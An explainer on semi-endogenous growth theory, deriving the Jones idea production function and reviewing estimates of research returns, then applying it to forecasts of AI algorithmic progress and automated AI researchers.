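# Semi-endogenous growth theory applied to AI research

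## What does the Jones model say about researchers and progress?

Semi-endogenous growth theory explains technological progress by the amount of research people do, and ties the long-run pace of progress to how fast the number of researchers grows. Economists call growth endogenous when it results from decisions inside a model, such as a firm's decision to fund a laboratory, and exogenous when the model simply assumes a trend. The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because research produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on quantities the model takes as given, mainly the growth of the population that supplies the researchers. The economist Charles Jones set out the theory in 1995. AI forecasters have since applied its central equation to AI research instead of the national economy, to estimate how a larger research workforce, human or automated, would affect the pace of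 progress in the field.

### Romer's model and the missing acceleration

Semi-endogenous growth theory began as a correction to the model in Romer's (1990) *Endogenous Technological Change*. That model based growth on the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it fully available to everyone else. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas with machines it depends on the number per person. This is why the absolute number of researchers matters in these models.

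Romer let A stand for the stock of ideas, which he counted as designs for new goods, and assumed that it grows according to

dA/dt = δ · H_A · A

Here dA/dt is the number of new designs per year, H_A is the human capital (schooling and training) at work in research, and δ is a constant for how productive research is. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the stock, and A drops out of the right-hand side:

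growth rate of A = δ · H_A

In Romer's model, doubling the amount of research talent permanently doubles the growth rate, which economists call a scale effect. Romer measured scale by human capital rather than population, so a large country with little schooling gains nothing from its size.

The result depends on the A at the end of Romer's equation, which makes a researcher's yearly output of designs exactly proportional to the number of designs that already exist. Romer compared two engineers with the same education, one working today and the other a century ago. Today's engineer gets more done because she can draw on a hundred more years of solved problems. Some benefit of this kind is plausible, but exact proportionality is a much stronger claim. Romer acknowledged this, writing that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the form partly for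 mathematical convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out. He said theory of this kind could not answer whether they were, because that was an empirical question.

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) compares the number of researchers with the rate of economic growth. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Yet the American growth rate hardly changed. Income per person grew by 1.81% a year between 1880 and 1929, by 1.75% between 1929 and 1987, and by 1.91% in the years after 1950. An economist in 1929 who extended the trend of the previous half-century to 1987 would have overestimated income per person by only about 5%.

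Those averages are imprecise because growth varies widely from year to year. Jones put the 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 at −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points, so growth could have risen, but not by as much as Romer's equation requires. If growth were proportional to research effort, a fivefold rise in researchers would have raised growth from 2% to about 10%.

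Jones also checked the equation more directly, against the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. This growth showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany and a downward one in France and Japan, while the number of researchers rose in all four countries. The mismatch remains if the four countries are pooled to allow for ideas crossing borders, because research effort rose in each of them. It is also hard to suppose that another force cancelled the scale effect, because that force would have had to strengthen exponentially, in step with the research workforce.

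Jones (1998), in *Growth*, notes that the economist Michael Kremer found faster growth at larger populations in data going back to one million BC. This appears to give Romer's model some support, since a scale effect predicts that pattern. Jones's alternative also fits the data, so the evidence that decides between the two models comes from the twentieth century.

### The idea production function

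Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept the core of Romer's model, in which growth comes from deliberate research, and changed the equation for new ideas. In its general form this equation, the idea production function, reads

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

where L is the number of researchers. The two exponents, λ (lambda) and φ (phi), replace Romer's assumption of strict proportionality. Romer's equation is the special case in which both equal 1.

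Progress is usually easier to discuss as a growth rate than as a count of new ideas. Dividing both sides by A, and writing β (beta) for 1 − φ, gives

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

This is the same equation in a second notation, which Jones also uses. E stands for research effort, which is broader than L because one can measure it by spending as well as by headcount. The constant θ (theta) replaces δ. It sets the units and the general productivity of research, and it does not affect the long-run growth rate.

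Because the equation is a product of powers, its exponents λ and β are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, with everything else fixed. If λ is 0.5, 1% more research effort raises the growth rate of A by about 0.5%, from 10% a year to 10.05%, for example. For large changes one has to apply the exponent itself, so doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

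The parameter λ describes how the rate of progress changes when more people do research at the same time. With λ equal to 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. In a patent race, the standard example, several firms work in parallel on the same invention, and the runners-up add little to the stock of knowledge. Jones's model permits any positive λ, so it does not require such waste.

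The value of φ, and so of β, reflects the net result of two opposite effects of past discoveries. Past discoveries can make today's researchers more productive by supplying methods, instruments, and results to build on. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls this the standing-on-shoulders effect, and it makes φ positive. Past discoveries can also use up the easy finds, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If this fishing-out effect outweighs the benefit of accumulated knowledge, φ is negative.

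The switch from φ to β moves the dividing line, and this causes some confusion. Suppose that A quadruples while research effort stays the same:

| φ | β | New ideas per year | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Romer) | 0 | 4 times as many | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | twice as many | one half |
| 0 | 1 | unchanged | one quarter |
| −1 | 2 | one quarter | one sixteenth |

In the row where φ is 0.5, the standing-on-shoulders effect dominates, meaning that each researcher produces more new ideas than before. The growth rate still halves because the stock of ideas has grown faster than the yearly additions to it. When economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, they usually mean that β is above zero, so a given percentage improvement takes more effort than it used to. This can be true even if each researcher finds more ideas than earlier researchers did.

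A β above zero resolves Jones's puzzle. Research effort rose, which pushed growth up, but the stock of ideas also rose, which pushed growth down, and the two effects roughly cancelled. In Romer's model β is zero, so a larger stock of ideas doesn't slow growth. If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A then grows exponentially. The growth rate can be constant only if the number of researchers is constant, which Romer assumed but the data contradict.

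φ, which measures how past discoveries affect research productivity, could still be slightly below 1. Jones grants that Romer's predictions will hold reasonably well if φ is close to 1. He objects to a theory whose main conclusions require φ to be exactly 1.

### The long-run growth rate

The model's best-known result concerns the balanced growth path, on which research effort and A each grow at a constant rate, though the two rates may differ. Deriving it takes little algebra but requires continuous growth rates, which are measured in log points. A quantity that doubles every year grows at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 log points per year, and one that triples every year grows at ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Unlike ordinary percentages, log points can be added across years. A quantity that doubles two years in a row grows by 2 ln 2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 log points in total, which corresponds to quadrupling.

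Write g_A for the growth rate of A and g_E for the growth rate of research effort, both in log points. The starting point is the production function:

g_A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g_A = ln θ + λ · ln E − β · ln A

Next, ask how each side changes over time. The constant ln θ does not change. The logarithm of E rises at the rate g_E, and the logarithm of A at the rate g_A. So

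rate of change of ln g_A = λ · g_E − β · g_A

On a balanced growth path g_A is constant by definition, which makes the left-hand side zero:

β · g_A = λ · g_E

The downward pull from harder ideas, on the left, exactly offsets the upward push from growing effort, on the right. Dividing by β, and writing r for the ratio λ/β, gives the long-run growth rate:

g_A = r · g_E

The ratio r is called the returns to research. It equals the number of doublings of A that each doubling of research effort produces in the long run. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every year, so g_E is 0.69. If r is 1, g_A is also 0.69 and A doubles every year. If r is 0.5, g_A is 0.35 and A doubles every two years.

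To check the second case in the production function, suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Each year E doubles, so E^λ grows by a factor of 1.41. A also grows by a factor of 1.41, so A^(−β) shrinks by that factor and the growth rate of A stays constant. Setting λ = 1 and β = 2 gives the same long-run path because the ratio is the same. From steady growth in both series, we can therefore infer the ratio r, but not how much of it comes from duplicated effort and how much from ideas getting harder to find.

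The third line of the derivation also shows why an economy with positive λ and β tends towards this path. If A is growing faster than r · g_E, the right-hand side is negative and growth slows; if A is growing more slowly, growth picks up. The long-run rate does not describe how long the adjustment takes or what happens to A when headcount jumps or stalls along the way.

In a national economy, the share of people who do research cannot rise above 100%, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population. Long-run growth in ideas is then r times population growth, and without population growth, exponential growth in ideas eventually fades. A subsidy that moves more people into research raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. The economists Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus had already derived the link to population growth in the 1960s, and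 Jones recounts that Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result". Others also found it peculiar and looked for models that avoid it by letting a growing population spread its researchers over more and more products.

Jones largely rejects the idea that better human researchers can substitute for more of them. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years of schooling multiply research effort by a fixed amount, and once everybody has had that schooling, it no longer makes effort grow. For quality to replace quantity, each generation would have to learn faster in proportion to what its parents knew, and there is hardly any evidence that people do.

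In Jones's model, the steady 2% growth of the twentieth century, which helped to refute Romer's model, was partly a coincidence of temporary forces rather than a balanced growth path. Jones (2002) found that the share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of one percent. A rising share makes research effort grow faster, but the share cannot rise forever. By Jones's later accounting, population growth explains only around 20% of American growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from rising education, a rising share of researchers worldwide and a better match between people and jobs, none of which can continue indefinitely. On this reading, American growth has run well above its long-run rate for decades.

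### From a national economy to AI research

The equation can be applied to a single field as well as a whole economy, because it needs only a measure of accumulated progress and a measure of research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI as the first step in a series of models. In this model, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability. A doubles when better methods let developers reach the same level with half the computing power. As one simple measure, the paper uses the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings of A, or 0.94 log points per year.

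Algorithmic efficiency is easier to measure than an economy's stock of ideas, which economists can only infer from productivity statistics. It is still a simplification, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a fuller measure would include how well systems perform on practical tasks and account for the fact that some improvements save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones.

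The meaning of r also depends on how progress is measured. Suppose that another index of AI performance doubles each time algorithmic efficiency quadruples. If r is 1 when progress is measured by algorithmic efficiency, it is 0.5 when progress is measured by the other index, even though the researchers and their discoveries are the same. An r estimated for national productivity or crop yields therefore cannot be used to estimate the r of AI research unless the two measures of progress are comparable.

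In the simplest version, research effort, E, is the number of people doing AI research and development. It can also be measured as spending, adjusted for rising wages and prices, or as a mix of labour and the computing power that researchers need for experiments. The measure should cover everyone whose ideas contribute to A. Jones warns against explaining the growth of Luxembourg or Singapore by the researchers who live there, since small countries rely largely on ideas from elsewhere. Similarly, if an AI company uses ideas from its competitors' papers, dividing its progress by its own headcount would make its researchers look more productive than they are.

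In AI, the population ceiling matters much less over the horizons that forecasters care about, because a small field can draw people and money from the rest of the economy and grow far faster than the population for many years. The formula g_A = r · g_E still applies if λ and β stay constant, with g_E as the growth in effort that the field can sustain. Constant λ and β are assumed for convenience, and Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption because returns may be high in one period of a field's history and low in the next.

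The other, more fundamental change is that E can come to depend on A. Jones's model takes the number of researchers as given, but if AI systems do research themselves, better algorithms mean more or better researchers. Progress then causes some of the growth in research effort as well as resulting from it, so the long-run formula, which takes g_E as given, no longer determines the pace of progress by itself.

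## What happens to progress when the number of researchers changes?

For a given growth rate of research effort, r determines the long-run growth rate of A, but the path to that rate depends on λ and β separately. Two fields with the same r can therefore respond quite differently when their number of researchers changes.

In two imaginary fields, research effort is simply headcount, which doubles every year. In the responsive field, λ and β both equal 1, so researchers don't duplicate each other's work, but each doubling of A halves the growth rate if headcount stays fixed. In the sluggish field, λ and β both equal 0.5, so researchers duplicate some of each other's work, but each doubling of A slows growth less. Since r is 1 in both fields, A also doubles every year in both. The names refer only to how quickly each field reacts when headcount departs from this trend.

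The derivation of the long-run rate also shows how growth behaves away from it. Its third line was

rate of change of ln g_A = λ · g_E − β · g_A

Write g for the current growth rate of A and g* for the long-run rate, r · g_E. Because λ · g_E equals β · g*, the right-hand side becomes β · (g* − g). The left-hand side is the proportional change in g, so multiplying both sides by g gives

dg/dt = β · g · (g* − g)

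Growth therefore moves back towards g* after a disturbance. When growth is close to g*, the gap closes at a rate of β · g* per year, which is 0.69 in the responsive field and 0.35 in the sluggish one.

### A one-time jump in staff

Suppose a burst of funding doubles the staff overnight, and headcount then goes on doubling every year from the higher base. The growth rate jumps by a factor of 2^λ, which is 2 in the responsive field and 1.41 in the sluggish field. A itself has not changed yet, so ideas are no harder to find than they were the day before. As the larger staff pushes A above its old path, the remaining ideas become harder to find than they would have been, and growth drifts back to g*. Solving the equation for g gives

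g(t) = g* / (1 + (g*/g₀ − 1) · e^(−β · g* · t))

where g₀ is the growth rate just after the jump. The table shows both fields as multiples of what they would have achieved without the extra staff.

| Time since the jump | Growth rate, responsive field | Growth rate, sluggish field | Level of A, responsive field | Level of A, sluggish field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
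| 1 year | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.26 |
| 2 years | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| 5 years | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Growth in the sluggish field rises less at first but stays higher for longer, and in both fields A ends up twice as high as on its old path (2^r times as high in general). The jump puts headcount one year ahead of schedule, and A eventually ends up one year ahead too.

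Economists call this a level effect because A moves to a permanently higher path with the same slope. A growth effect, such as the scale effect in Romer's model, changes the slope.

A level effect can take a long time to appear in full. Jones calculated the half-life of the adjustment, the time growth takes to get halfway back to its long-run rate, for an economy whose long-run growth in ideas is 1% a year. If growth starts at 2%, the half-life is 41 years with β equal to 1, 14 years with β equal to 3, and 203 years with β equal to 0.2. In the responsive field, where β is also 1 and growth also starts at twice its long-run rate, the same formula gives about seven months. The half-life is shorter because A doubles every year in that field, so the field uses up easy ideas far faster than a national economy does.

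The equation treats every new researcher as fully productive from the first day. In practice, recruits need training, so growth would rise less at first and more gradually.

### A hiring freeze

Now suppose that both fields stop hiring and keep the staff they have. Headcount growth is zero, so the long-run growth rate is zero as well, and the equation reduces to dg/dt = −β · g². If g* now stands for the growth rate before the freeze, the solution is

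g(t) = g* / (1 + β · g* · t)

After five years, growth has fallen to about 22% of its old rate in the responsive field and 37% in the sluggish field. The responsive field slows faster when hiring stops, just as it gained faster from extra staff. A has risen 4.5-fold in the responsive field and 7.5-fold in the sluggish field, compared with 32-fold if hiring had continued.

Progress slows but doesn't stop, because the existing researchers keep working. In the responsive field, where φ is 0, they add the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. The first doubling of A after the freeze takes 17 months, the second 35 months and the third 69 months. In the sluggish field, where φ is 0.5, the yearly additions increase, but more slowly than the stock does. In both fields, the percentage growth rate approaches zero while A keeps growing without limit.

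The slowdown is also easy to miss at first. In the first year of the freeze, A still grows by 69% in the responsive field and by 81% in the sluggish field, instead of the usual 100%. Someone looking only at that year might conclude that the field no longer needed a growing number of researchers.

If headcount shrinks, A does have a ceiling. Jones derived this result with falling birth rates in mind and called it the "empty planet" scenario. If staff in the two fields halved every year, A would only ever double once more in the responsive field and twice more in the sluggish field. The ceiling exists even if β is zero, because a workforce that shrinks at a steady rate can do only a finite amount of further research.

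### Permanently slower hiring

In the third case, headcount starts to double every two years instead of every year. The growth rate of A does not drop immediately, because the fields have as many researchers as they had the day before. It then declines in both fields towards a long-run rate of 0.35 log points per year, half the old rate, at which A doubles every two years. After five years, it has fallen to 55% of the old rate in the responsive field and 63% in the sluggish field.

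This is a growth effect, so the shortfall against the old path keeps widening and eventually doubles every two years, whereas the gain from a one-time jump settles at a fixed factor. Returning to the old pace of hiring would restore the old growth rate, but A would stay behind its original path unless the field also made up the missing headcount.

Research employment in the rich countries has grown much faster than their workforces since 1950. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) estimates how much lower productivity would have been after 50 years if the share of workers in research had stopped rising in 1950, so that the number of researchers grew only as fast as the workforce, at 1% a year. With r fixed at 0.2, productivity ends up 32% below its trend if λ is 1 and 17% below if λ is 0.25. The long-run growth rate is the same in both calculations, but the loss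 is larger when λ is higher because, for a given r, a higher λ requires a higher β, which makes growth fall more quickly.

### Cumulative research effort

All three cases follow from a more general result. The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A, so the production function can take the form

A^(β−1) · dA/dt = θ · E^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which A^β/β changes. Adding up both sides over time, from a starting stock A₀, gives

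A^β = A₀^β + β · θ · ∫E^λ dt

Jones derives this formula in an appendix and notes that it holds for any history of research, steady or erratic. The integral is the total research done since the start, with each moment's effort discounted for duplication. The stock of ideas today therefore depends on this total rather than on the current number of researchers. When the total is large relative to the starting stock, doubling the total multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 2 if β is 1 and 4 if β is 0.5.

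With λ equal to 1, a thousand researchers working for one year contribute as much to the total as a hundred working for ten years. With λ equal to 0.5, the smaller team contributes about three times as much over its ten years, because fewer people get in each other's way. Spreading the work over more years therefore saves labour, but the larger team finishes nine years earlier.

The formula also implies that the percentage effect of a temporary surge in headcount fades, and that a lasting effect on the level of A requires headcount to stay above its old path. Suppose the responsive field doubles its staff for one year and then returns to its old headcount path. At the end of that year, A is 50% higher than it would have been. Four years later, it is only 3% higher, because the surge added a fixed amount to a running total that keeps growing exponentially.

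In this formula, old research never loses its value, although productivity studies often assume that it does. Jones cites a baseline estimate from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that the stock of past research depreciates by about 8.8% a year. With depreciation, a hiring freeze would slow progress more, because some of the staff's work would only replace obsolete knowledge.

### American growth since 1950

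Jones used the formula g_A = r · g_E, which holds whenever growth rates are constant, to work out where American growth had come from. The number of researchers is the size of the workforce multiplied by the share of workers who do research, so its growth has two parts. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of researchers in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom grew by 4.8% a year, with 1.2 points coming from a larger workforce and 3.6 points from a rising research share. Jones found that the model fit the growth record with an r of about 0.27. By this estimate, the larger workforce added 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth and the rising research share added 1.0 point.

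*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) extended the exercise to 2007. Jones's 2022 review added rough estimates for two sources that the earlier versions had left out. The table gives the contributions in percentage points a year.

| Source of growth | Jones, 1950–1993 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones, since 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger population or workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
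| Rising share of workers in research | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Education and other skills | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Better match between people and jobs | – | – | 0.3 |
| More people in work | – | – | 0.2 |
| Total growth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last column shows income per person, and the other two show output per hour. In all three, population growth accounts for about a fifth of the total or less, and most of the rest consists of successive level effects over decades.

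The exact split between population growth and the rising research share is uncertain. For the 2022 figures, Jones assumed that r was one third and that the workforce grew by 1% a year, and attributed the remaining growth in ideas to the rising research share. Official statistics also miss much informal research. If part of the recorded increase comes from companies formally labeling work they already did as research, the true research share rose more slowly. In the 2002 paper, halving the growth of the research share raises population's contribution to only 25% of growth. In the paper's other calculations, with r from 0.05 to 0.33, the contribution is between 3% and 20%.

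A preliminary paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, breaks down the same growth differently. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the figure is 57%. Both figures depend on estimates of automation obtained by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Their result is compatible with the earlier accounting, because it concerns how new ideas raised productivity, while the table concerns what made the supply of ideas grow. It suggests that extra researchers would have achieved much less if industry had not kept automating tasks with improving machines.

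### Why fast hiring is not a permanent trend

Jones calls the U.S. growth record a constant growth path, meaning that growth rates are steady for a time but at least one of the forces behind them must eventually end. Growth statistics alone cannot distinguish this from a balanced growth path, so one has to check whether the inputs can keep growing at the same rate. A share of the workforce cannot, because it is capped at 100%.

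Less than 1% of workers in the five countries did research in 1993, and a share of 1% growing at 3.6% a year would take almost 130 years to reach the limit of 100%. But growth in research employment can slow long before then. According to Jones, it fell in the United States from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018. If that 38% drop is permanent, long-run growth falls by the same proportion. Adding China and Russia to the rich countries removes most of the slowdown, though Jones leaves open how much of China's research extends the frontier and how much catches up with it.

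If all the temporary sources ran out, American growth would fall from 2% a year to about 0.3%. Jones does not predict when this would happen, or rule out new level effects in the meantime. As China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers worldwide might increase three- to sevenfold. If r is one third, that would raise incomes by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. He estimates that if half of this gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to growth each year.

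A small, fast-growing field runs out of potential researchers much sooner than a country does. A field with 10,000 people that doubles every year would need more than 10 million after ten years, and the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, by the OECD count that Jones cites. If headcount growth then drops to 20% a year and r is 1, the long-run growth of A drops from 100% a year to 20%. Forecasters could not predict this slowdown by extending the trend from the boom years, when staff and A both doubled every year. Forecasts that assume AI companies' research staff will keep growing at recent rates could likewise overestimate progress, unless AI systems take over enough of the work for research effort to grow with A.

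## How much is lost when more researchers work at the same time?

The parameter λ determines how much extra researchers immediately speed up a field's progress. Ten times as many researchers raise the rate of progress by a factor of 10^λ, which is 10 if λ is 1, 5.6 if λ is 0.75 and 2.5 if λ is 0.4. Progressing ten times as fast requires 10^(1/λ) times as many researchers, which is a very large increase when λ is low.

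| λ | Rate of progress with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed for ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 22 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 316 times |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 100,000 times |

These are immediate effects, before faster progress makes the remaining ideas harder to find. λ also measures how much one more researcher adds to the rate of progress, relative to the average researcher. If λ is 0.4, one more researcher adds 40% as much.

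Forecasters often set λ to 1 or 0.75, while most statistical estimates are much lower. A low estimate can mean that researchers waste effort when they work in parallel, or that the data overstate how much research effort grew.

### Why extra researchers add less

Even without a patent race, researchers can duplicate each other's discoveries by chance. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising problems, and each researcher picks one at random and solves it within a year. On average, ten researchers solve between nine and ten different problems, a hundred solve 63, and a thousand solve practically all of them. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies output by 6.6 (λ = 0.82), and the second by only 1.6 (λ = 0.2). In this example λ falls as the field gets more crowded, so a single value is accurate only over a limited range of researcher numbers.

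Coordination takes time even if nobody repeats anyone else's work. A team of ten has 45 pairs of colleagues who might need to keep each other informed, and a team of a hundred has 4,950. λ should include the research time lost to this coordination.

Some research steps also have to happen in sequence, however many people are available. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss a version of this problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which they credit to Phil Trammell. A growing workforce first takes on the tasks that are easiest to divide, and eventually additional researchers have almost nothing useful to do until the next experiment finishes. MacAskill and Moorhouse model this by making the growth rate of A rise with the logarithm of the number of researchers, with units chosen so that λ starts at 0.75. Ten million times as many researchers then raise the rate of progress about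 13-fold, compared with about 178,000-fold if λ stayed at 0.75. A value of λ that fits modest changes in headcount may therefore be badly wrong for very large ones.

Falling average talent is a separate problem, which affects how economists measure research effort. If the most able people become researchers first, later recruits bring less ability, and a headcount overstates the growth of effort. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while their number rose about sixfold. They inferred ability from earnings. For example, people who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to choosing other work were less able than average. Most of the estimated decline comes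 from the expansion of college education, which brought less able people into the pool of possible researchers. The exact figure depends on assuming that abilities follow a log-normal distribution, especially for the decades before detailed survey data were available.

By these figures, total research ability grew about threefold while headcount grew sixfold. Even if there were no duplication and the true λ were 1, an economist who measured research input by headcount would infer a λ of about 0.62.

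In a supplement to the same paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compared inventors by the decade of their first patent and found a similar pattern. Inventors who started in the 2010s received roughly 43% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the gap may partly reflect differences in experience, which the data cannot fully separate from ability.

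The talent effect depends on the share of people who do research, while duplication depends on the number of researchers. If a population doubles and the same share of people become researchers, their average ability need not change, but more of them may still pursue the same ideas. Ekerdt and Wu therefore treat the losses from a λ below 1 as permanent and the fall in talent as temporary, since it ends when the research share stops rising.

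### Estimates from patents and national data

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines published estimates of λ in a meta-regression, which treats each estimate as a data point and tests which features of the studies go with higher or lower values. The average estimate was around 0.2, which would mean that ten times as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast. The estimates varied widely, and Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not represent all the results researchers obtained.

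The average estimate was higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, included links between countries or used instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in effort that progress did not cause. It was lower in studies that used population to measure research effort. This pattern fits the idea that poor measurement lowers the estimates, since measuring effort crudely usually weakens its statistical link to progress. But the differences between studies don't show which value is correct.

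*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) collects earlier estimates with a similar spread. The patent equations in its table relate the patents of American firms or industries to their own research spending.

| Type of data | Estimates of λ |
|---|---|
| Patent equations for American firms and industries | 0.12–0.34, with one estimate of 0.56 |
| Patents across OECD countries | 0.20–0.85 |
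| Growth model for the United States and Germany | 0.10–0.48 |
| International time-series model | 0.21 |

Based on this literature, Besiroglu and colleagues chose 0.4 for the illustrations in their paper. Their model has separate exponents for scientists and for research capital such as equipment and computers, so the 0.4 describes how research output responds when more scientists share the same equipment. If the equipment grows as well, the two exponents add up, and output rises by more.

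By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75, which they take from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues and describe as conservative. With this value, a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress about 32-fold. With the average of 0.2 from Sequeira and Neves, the same increase would speed up progress only 2.5-fold.

The choice of λ matters much less for long-run growth if economists estimate β from the same historical record. In the American estimates that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 also lowers β from 3.1 to 2.4, so r stays at about 0.3. The choice of λ matters most for forecasts of a sudden increase in research effort.

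### From one firm to a whole field

Much of the evidence for a low λ comes from firm-level estimates, which can be higher than the field's λ if companies compete for the same inventions. Suppose ten equal firms compete for 100 patents a year, and each wins a share in proportion to its research. If one firm doubles its research, its patents rise from 10 to about 18, an elasticity of 0.86. But the extra patents all come from its competitors, and the field still produces 100, so the field's λ is zero.

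A field's λ can be higher than the estimate for a single firm if each firm has a limited range of problems to work on. Suppose that doubling a firm's research raises its output by only 23%, an elasticity of 0.3. If the number of firms doubles instead, and each works on different problems, total output doubles and the field's λ is 1. Firm-level patents also leave out the benefit to other firms that build on the new ideas, which is another reason a low estimate for one firm doesn't imply a low λ for its field.

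It can also be hard to decide whose research to count. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the example of chess software, where an economist might count only the developers of the leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. For the same amount of progress, faster growth in the count makes each percentage increase in effort look less productive.

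Changes in patent law can alter how many patents companies file without any change in the amount of research. Erdil and colleagues point out that if an economist uses patents to measure research effort, such changes make progress appear insensitive to effort, and the estimate of λ is too low. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of output, because they give a minor improvement the same weight as a major invention.

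These problems make it risky to apply the average of 0.2 to AI research. They don't show that λ is 0.75 or 1 either, because duplication between competing companies would make the field's λ lower than some firm-level estimates.

### Can many weak researchers replace one strong one?

The equation has a more basic problem if some researchers can do work that others cannot do at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible. The same reasoning applies to using many copies of a weak AI system in place of a stronger one.

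A lower λ doesn't solve this problem. It changes how much progress a given amount of effort produces, but the model still adds everyone's effort into one total, and enough students can match any total.

A natural reply is to weight researchers by quality. If Radford is as productive as 1,000 students, he counts as 1,000 units of effort and each student as one. This clearly improves on a headcount, which counts Radford and a student equally. Weighting also works well enough if the mix of abilities stays the same, because headcount and weighted effort then grow at the same rate. The objection matters most when the mix changes quickly, for example during a hiring boom or when a company adds large numbers of AI systems whose abilities differ from those of its human staff.

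But the weights are difficult to measure. One common correction divides research spending by average pay, on the assumption that more able people earn more. Suppose a field hires six times as many people and their average ability halves. Total ability triples. If employers pay the same amount for each unit of ability, total pay also triples and average pay halves. Dividing total pay by average pay gives a sixfold increase, which is the increase in headcount. Ekerdt and Wu show that the correct calculation would divide spending by the price of a fixed amount of ability, but economists can't infer that price from average pay unless they already know how average ability changed.

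Tadepalli's objection would apply even if the weights were perfect, because any fixed exchange rate still allows enough students to replace Radford. If no student can solve a problem, a thousand students may not solve it either. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played against tens of thousands of people. Four world-class players suggested moves, and the participants analysed the options and voted. Kasparov won, but this is limited evidence because it was one game and voting may be a poor way to combine people's knowledge.

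Tadepalli models research as a set of separate tasks, some of which AI systems cannot perform, however many copies a company runs. In the simpler equation, quality-weighted effort is a reasonable approximation only if the added researchers can do the same kinds of work as the existing ones.

### Would λ be higher for AI researchers?

Copies of an AI system do not dilute talent, since the thousandth copy is as able as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that λ would therefore be closer to 1 for AI researchers than for people. They cite Ekerdt and Wu as finding that falling ability accounts for about half of the apparent stepping on toes effect. But Ekerdt and Wu did not estimate that share in their 2024 paper. They fixed λ at 1 and used the fall in ability to revise the estimated effect of past discoveries on research productivity. The talent argument also applies only to values of λ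 based on headcounts, because weighting human researchers by ability already accounts for differences in talent.

AI researchers might also coordinate better than people. Copies could exchange complete records of their experiments, and a company could give each copy a different problem. In the earlier example with 100 problems, a hundred researchers who choose at random solve 63, but a hundred who divide up the list solve all of them. This advantage is conjecture, and it would probably be smaller between competing companies, which have reasons to keep their results secret.

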